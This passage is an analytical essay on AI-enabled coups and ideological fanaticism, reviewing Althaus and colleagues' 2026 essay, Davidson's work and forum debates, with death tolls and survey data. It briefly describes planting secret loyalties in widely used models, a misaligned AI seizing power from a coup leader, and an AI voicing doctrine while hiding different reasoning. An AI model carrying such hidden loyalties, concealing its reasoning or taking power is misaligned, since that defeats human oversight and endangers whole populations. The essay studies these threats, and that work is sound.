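Devoted followers are valuable because they obey dangerous or repugnant orders. If AI systems would obey the same orders from anyone who controlled them, an opportunist would no longer need to inspire or imitate devotion. In the example above, if ideologues lost their higher chance of success but were still twice as likely to try, their share of winners would fall from 31% to 18%.

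AI could also reduce their advantage in trying. Many cautious people may never attempt a coup because failure usually means prison or death. If AI made an attempt safer, more of them might be tempted. Suppose 50% of the ideologues and 40% of the opportunists now try, and 20% of all attempts succeed. The number of winners would be:

- ideologues: 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10
- opportunists: 900 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 72

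Ideologues would now make up only 12% of those who seize power, but their number would rise from 4 to 10. AI could therefore lower the share of usurpers who are ideologues while making it more likely that an ideologue takes over somewhere.

As seizing power becomes easier, the people who succeed will more closely resemble everyone in a position to try. Few people who run AI companies are revolutionaries, which is some reason to expect fewer ideologues of the traditional kind. But an executive might come to believe that AI will decide humanity's future and that a rival would ruin it. That executive could see a takeover as a rescue, and would have much the same reasons as a revolutionary to accept extreme measures.

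Human followers might also remain useful for some time. Planting a secret loyalty in a widely used model would probably take several skilled engineers who could keep quiet for months. Engineers who share a cause are harder to bribe than engineers paid for their silence, who might talk if someone else offered more. A small group of believers inside a company might therefore have an advantage until AI could do the engineers' work too.

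A usurper without human allies would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that a misaligned AI could then more easily seize power for itself, because the coup leader would have few people to help control it. That danger might deter a cautious opportunist, but an ideologue who thought the alternative was catastrophe might accept it.

### Would secure power make a usurper kinder?

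Davidson suggests in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people willing to seize power for themselves and a small group are more likely than others to have dark traits, and that some would be vengeful or sadistic. He also argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. If he is right, we could infer from a successful coup that the winner lacked restraint, but we would learn much less about what they wanted to do with power.

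He still sees some reason for hope. People with dark traits often treat others badly because they benefit from it. A world ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would gain little by mistreating anyone, and so might behave better than before.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that past conquerors had practical reasons to treat some people well, because they needed supporters. If Hitler could have replaced anyone he chose with an AI, the commenter argued, he might have killed far more people. Another commenter replied that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, such as love or admiration, so a ruler would want to keep humans around. But a ruler who wants others to cower also needs other people. The first commenter added that people keep expanding what they count as a basic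 need, and that a ruler might find AI companions just as satisfying.

In 2026 some writers on AI risk went further than Davidson and argued that secure power would improve most rulers. Past rulers had to fear that a rival would kill them and their families, and their advisers often lied to them. A ruler with an obedient and honest superintelligence would have neither problem, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, the main danger is the small minority of people who enjoy cruelty. Critics replied that comfort often makes people complacent, and that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might still want to control what people say.

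There is no fair historical test, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. Stalin came fairly close after 1945, when he had beaten Germany and had no serious rival at home. Yet in 1950 he had several leading Leningrad officials shot, and shortly before his death the police were arresting Kremlin doctors for an imaginary murder plot. An optimist could reply that he was old and ill and could not know who was loyal. An AI that read everyone's messages might have reassured him, or it might have shown him more remarks that made him suspicious.

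Davidson's hopeful argument also applies much better to opportunists than to ideologues. Leopold's agents would have had no reason to terrorise villagers if machines had collected the rubber. But a ruler who sincerely believes that heretics deserve punishment would still want to punish them after becoming rich and safe.

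## How much does ideological fanaticism threaten the long-term future?

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues, 2026), posted that February on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics whose AI systems obey them rather than from AI that escapes human control. One of the essay's concerns is that a ruler who thinks heretics deserve to suffer could do far more harm with machines that made the punishment endless and easy to inflict.

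In the essay's model, a fanatic combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics have a lot of all three. A "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi views but revised them in response to evidence, might eventually abandon them. A person who is certain but feels no hatred has no motive for mass harm, and hatred does little damage if the person who feels it won't use violence.

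Fanatics in this sense currently have little power. Althaus and colleagues count only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. They also estimate that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views, but this figure is much less reliable. They meant to measure fanaticism by support for ideological violence. Part of their evidence on Christians, however, is a poll asking Americans whether God has called Christians to exercise dominion over society, and someone who opposes all violence could agree with that.

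### Counting the dead since 1800

Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst intentional mass killings since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo and the First World War. They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, and the ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million total deaths.

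A second analysis covered the events with more than 500,000 deaths and classified the killers by motive and type of regime. Fanatics were responsible for 174 million of 253 million deaths, or 69%. Non-fanatics were responsible for 40 million, which leaves about 39 million in neither group. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

These results depend on several judgements. The list splits the Second World War into three entries, so counting it once would make room for two other events. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. The totals for three nineteenth-century cases include deaths from disease and hunger, because the records rarely separate them from violent deaths.

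The rule about intention matters more. It includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine, on the ground that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It excludes the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines in British India (25 to 30 million), where the authorities' policies made hunger worse without aiming to starve people. The table shows what would happen to the 69% if each excluded famine counted as 30 million deaths:

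| Events counted | Deaths by fanatics ÷ all deaths (millions) | Fanatical share |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 174 ÷ 253 | 69% |
| Adding British India as non-fanatical | 174 ÷ 283 | 61% |
| Adding both, with the Great Leap as non-fanatical | 174 ÷ 313 | 56% |
| Adding both, with the Great Leap as fanatical | 204 ÷ 313 | 65% |

The majority remains after all of these changes. To overturn it without adding any events, a critic would have to reclassify about 48 million deaths as non-fanatical. Someone who saw most of the Second World War as ordinary conquest might reclassify much of that number on that basis alone.

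Replying to critics on the forum, Althaus defended the focus on intention by arguing that advanced technology should eventually prevent deaths from hunger and disease, so the future will depend increasingly on what powerful people want. Deliberate killings, he argued, are better evidence of what they want than accidental deaths are. One commenter replied that wild animals already suffer far more than the victims of any massacre, and that people might preserve this suffering simply because they like nature. Althaus answered that nature lovers don't want the suffering itself, so they might accept a way to remove it. His answer is reasonable, but it assumes that someone with power will care enough to offer them a way.

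One weakness of the coding is that it counts fanaticism as a major driver whenever it was among the handful of most important causes of an atrocity. Several causes can meet this low bar at once. Althaus and colleagues write that competition for power was present in essentially all the atrocities, and if it was also a major cause each time, it would count as a major driver of all ten. The data therefore support the claim that fanaticism is dangerous much better than the claim that it is more dangerous than competition for power.

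### Would people create hell if they could?

Most people want some wrongdoers to suffer, but within limits. To find out how many would set no limit, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. The criteria included passing two attention checks. The researchers also asked what percentage of humanity deserved "extremely happy lives" and what percentage deserved "unbearable pain forever", and excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

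Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7. One said that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted an answer as consistent only if the person agreed with the statement, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The ranges cover the countries in each group:

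| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that causes deserving people unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who endorsed creating hell tended to score higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, and plenty of people without fanatical views must have endorsed it too.

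The Pakistani results show how fragile such answers are. About 51% of participants agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. The researchers had already discarded 87% of the Pakistani sample for failing their criteria. In every country, people rushing through a paid online survey may have read the questions as a chance to say how much they dislike evil. Someone thinking of a few dozen tyrants probably didn't work out that one per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. The samples were also unrepresentative, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions.

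Althaus and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and hope that few people would act on their answers. But they point out that with a powerful enough AI, acting on a preference might take no more effort than answering a survey. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and both Christianity and Islam leave that judgement to God. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what believers would do, though it suggests that the idea of endless punishment wouldn't shock everyone who might gain power.

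### What would a fanatic want on reflection?

Some researchers hope to avoid such outcomes by building AI that serves people's idealised preferences. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI acts on the wishes people would have if they learned more, thought for longer and became better by their own standards. If a theocrat told such an AI to torture heretics, it might protect them instead, because he would have wanted that if he had understood more.

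Althaus and colleagues doubt that superintelligent AI would lead fanatics to give up their beliefs. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who obtains such an AI in 2040, after decades of ordering torture and executions. To accept the truth, he would have to conclude that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. They suspect that such a man most deeply wants vindication. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him the pain of that conclusion and reshape the world to fit his beliefs. If asked what kind of person he wished he were, he might say a more devout one. Althaus notes that Holden Karnofsky made similar points in an earlier podcast, where Karnofsky also argued that aligned AI could be bad.

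Defenders of idealisation can reply that such values depend on false factual beliefs. The Khmer Rouge killed its own officials because it believed in a network of traitors, and Nazis believed in a Jewish conspiracy. A person who really understood that neither existed would have lost the main reason for the killing. This reply gets some support from experiments in which conversation with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs.

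What the theocrat ends up wanting depends largely on the order in which the AI proceeds. It could first work out what he would believe with full information, and then what he would want given those beliefs. If his religion is false, he would give up most of his programme. Alternatively, the AI could first ask which changes to his beliefs he would welcome, and rule out the rest. He thinks doubt is a sin, so almost nothing would change. Yudkowsky's defenders have the first procedure in mind, but the theocrat would be giving the instructions and would probably choose the second. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some fanatics might accept the first procedure if somebody pointed out that more knowledge can only confirm their beliefs, provided those beliefs are true.

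Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be wise enough to let it correct their morals. But a group could steal the technology without acquiring that wisdom.

Correcting the facts would also leave some values unchanged. The belief that evil people deserve to suffer is not a factual mistake in the way that belief in a conspiracy is. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky knows a great deal about the causes of behaviour, yet he has described a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he says he would never want to act on it. A fanatic with better information would probably see fewer people as enemies, but might still want to punish those who remained.

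Idealisation would therefore moderate some fanatics but not others, and nobody can observe what a person would want after perfect reflection. Relying on idealisation would be unwise where nothing else could stop the ruler.

### How AI could change the outside corrections

Foreign armies brought down some of the worst regimes, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. AI could remove this check by giving one power an overwhelming lead over its rivals, although several American companies and China are all developing advanced systems. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that more than one major power would remain after transformative AI, up from around 50% in 2024.

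A fanatical state might threaten the long-term future even if its rivals survive. If AI makes defence much easier than attack, such a state could keep its neighbours out indefinitely, as North Korea does with nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues worry that fanatics who held even 1% of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. AI might also help rivals, perhaps by making treaties easier to verify. But treaties with fanatics are harder to reach because people believe their threats more readily than their promises.

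Subordinates can disobey a ruler, but he could use AI to watch them more closely and eventually replace them. Losing this check may matter least under the most totalitarian regimes, since popular protest did not bring down Stalin, Mao or the Nazis. But AI could also make refusal more common. If developers trained military and police systems to refuse illegal orders, every copy could refuse at once, with no family for the ruler to threaten. Whoever controlled the training could remove this safeguard, so it would protect a country only if it was in place before the ruler gained that control.

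Dogma can weaken a regime by causing practical failures. Nazi hostility to "Jewish physics" helped to hold back Germany's nuclear programme and drove talented scientists abroad. Islamic State committed scarce fighters to Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because of a prophecy that the final battle would take place there. A regime that demands that an AI agree with its doctrine may likewise get worse advice than a rival that wants accurate answers.

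Regimes have found two ways to limit the damage that dogma does to their science and technology. They can allow honest thinking in a few fields that matter for power, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany with rockets, or steal what freer societies invent. AI could make both easier. A government could use one system for propaganda and another for engineering, or steal a model that its own scientists could not have built. Althaus and colleagues add that a single AI might learn to repeat the doctrine to users while basing its hidden reasoning on evidence.

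AI could also hide a doctrine's failures by making a country rich. Hunger forced Lenin to abandon grain requisitioning and China's leaders to retreat from the Great Leap Forward. If machines produced plenty of food no matter what the government did, a mistaken doctrine might never cause a crisis. An honest AI could partly make up for this by revealing problems that officials are too afraid to report.

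Death has been the only correction that no ruler could escape. China's market reforms could begin only after Mao died. Life extension or a computer emulation of the ruler's brain might let one person govern forever, and an AGI that enforced the ruler's wishes after the ruler's death could have much the same effect. AI seems unlikely to strengthen this correction, except by making assassination easier. A ruler's death doesn't always bring change, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. But removing death would probably do more than any of the other changes to make one person's beliefs permanent.

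### Is unequal power the real danger?

One critic on LessWrong thinks Althaus and colleagues have picked the wrong target. Abolishing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler, the critic writes, but not the next Genghis Khan, who simply wanted an empire. The Mongols could kill on such a scale because they had found a very effective way of fighting, and European colonisers had far better weapons than the people they conquered. On this view, ideology often accompanies such violence without driving it. Even a kind ruler's values may drift, so the critic sees only one lasting protection, which is to spread power widely enough for others to fight back.

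The essay's side replied that a wand that prevented or softened eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would be worth having. It also cited scholarship suggesting that Genghis Khan came to believe Heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. The critic answered that the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The more important reply from the essay's side was that a conqueror without a creed has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and, unlike a fanatic, might accept a compromise or reconsider his aims.

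The two sides also disagreed about whether unequal power causes violence at all. Those defending the essay argued that wars become more likely when powers are evenly matched, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, were unusually peaceful. This is a weak example because those years included the Rwandan genocide and a war in Congo that killed vast numbers of people, mostly through disease and hunger. The United States also had elections, courts and a free press throughout, so power was still divided within the dominant country.

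The critic is more convincing about prevention. People can limit how much power anyone holds without first identifying the fanatics, and such limits also protect against opportunists and against good rulers who change for the worse. Beliefs matter more if prevention fails and somebody gains absolute power, because the outcome then depends greatly on whether that person wants comfort, glory or the punishment of the wicked.

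### Do liberal and technocratic creeds escape scrutiny?

In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist objected that dangerous ideologies don't always look like zealotry. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno argued that reason can become a tool of domination once people reduce it to calculation and control. The sociologist's example was the massacre of Indonesian communists in 1965–66, which the United States supported while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone.

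Althaus replied that the Nazis had rejected the Enlightenment's commitment to evidence from the start and kept only its machinery. He called the American role in Indonesia horrible, but blamed it on fanatical anti-communism and said liberal democracies had failed to live up to their principles. Another commenter pointed out that Marxists say the same about Stalin. Althaus answered that the CIA had to hide its operations because they conflicted with the system's principles, and that Americans later declassified the documents and condemned what they found. Lenin, by contrast, had designed his system to concentrate power in one party, Althaus said.

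This is a good argument for free institutions, but a weaker one for liberals' confidence in their own judgement. Declassification came decades too late to help the victims. Another commenter noted that British officials had used classical liberal ideas to justify doing little about major famines, and the essay's rule about intention leaves out deaths like these. Althaus agreed that liberals should not be complacent about their own errors.

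Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, could also justify extreme measures. One forum commenter feared that a dogmatic person would see almost infinite benefits in the distant future and conclude that any means were acceptable now. The same arithmetic can make a million deaths look worthwhile for the sake of ten billion lives. Althaus and colleagues concede in a footnote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, might itself become fanatical.

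Outsiders worry about longtermism's influence as well as its logic. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that longtermism and effective altruism have attracted powerful supporters and outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. Few longtermists fit all three parts of the model of fanaticism, since most reject violence. But people close to the leading AI companies can do damage with much less certainty and hatred than people without power would need.

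### Proposed remedies

Althaus and colleagues recommend familiar political measures, such as protecting democracy and reducing polarisation, but admit that none is exceptionally promising. They are keener on measures aimed at AI: preventing AI-enabled coups, controlling access to advanced chips, giving AI systems a humane character, and designing institutions that fanatics can't exploit.

Preventing coups is the most attractive of these because its value doesn't depend on who is right about motives. Audits for secret loyalties would hinder fanatics and opportunists equally. Screening individuals for fanaticism would be much less practical. Althaus and colleagues consider most existing tests for related traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, almost useless for this purpose, and a commenter asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical.

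Chip controls can keep computing power away from fanatical governments, but they also widen the lead of whoever already has the most. Another commenter argued that if the United States won a race to superintelligence, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a chief executive or a company board would control the AI. If so, denying chips to autocracies would need to be combined with limits on power in the United States.

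Training AI systems to be honest and compassionate could help ordinary users and might slow down someone trying to seize power illegitimately. But developers have different goals. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". A fanatic with control of a model could deliberately retrain it to behave that way. Public tests for fanatical traits would at least show customers and regulators which models to avoid.

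The most ambitious proposal is a founding charter for the world after AGI, with a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Nearly everyone, including most religious believers, could accept this ban without giving up much of what else they want. But it would have to apply inside every territory, and a state that AI had made impossible to invade could ignore it. The best time to agree on it would be before any state became impossible to invade.
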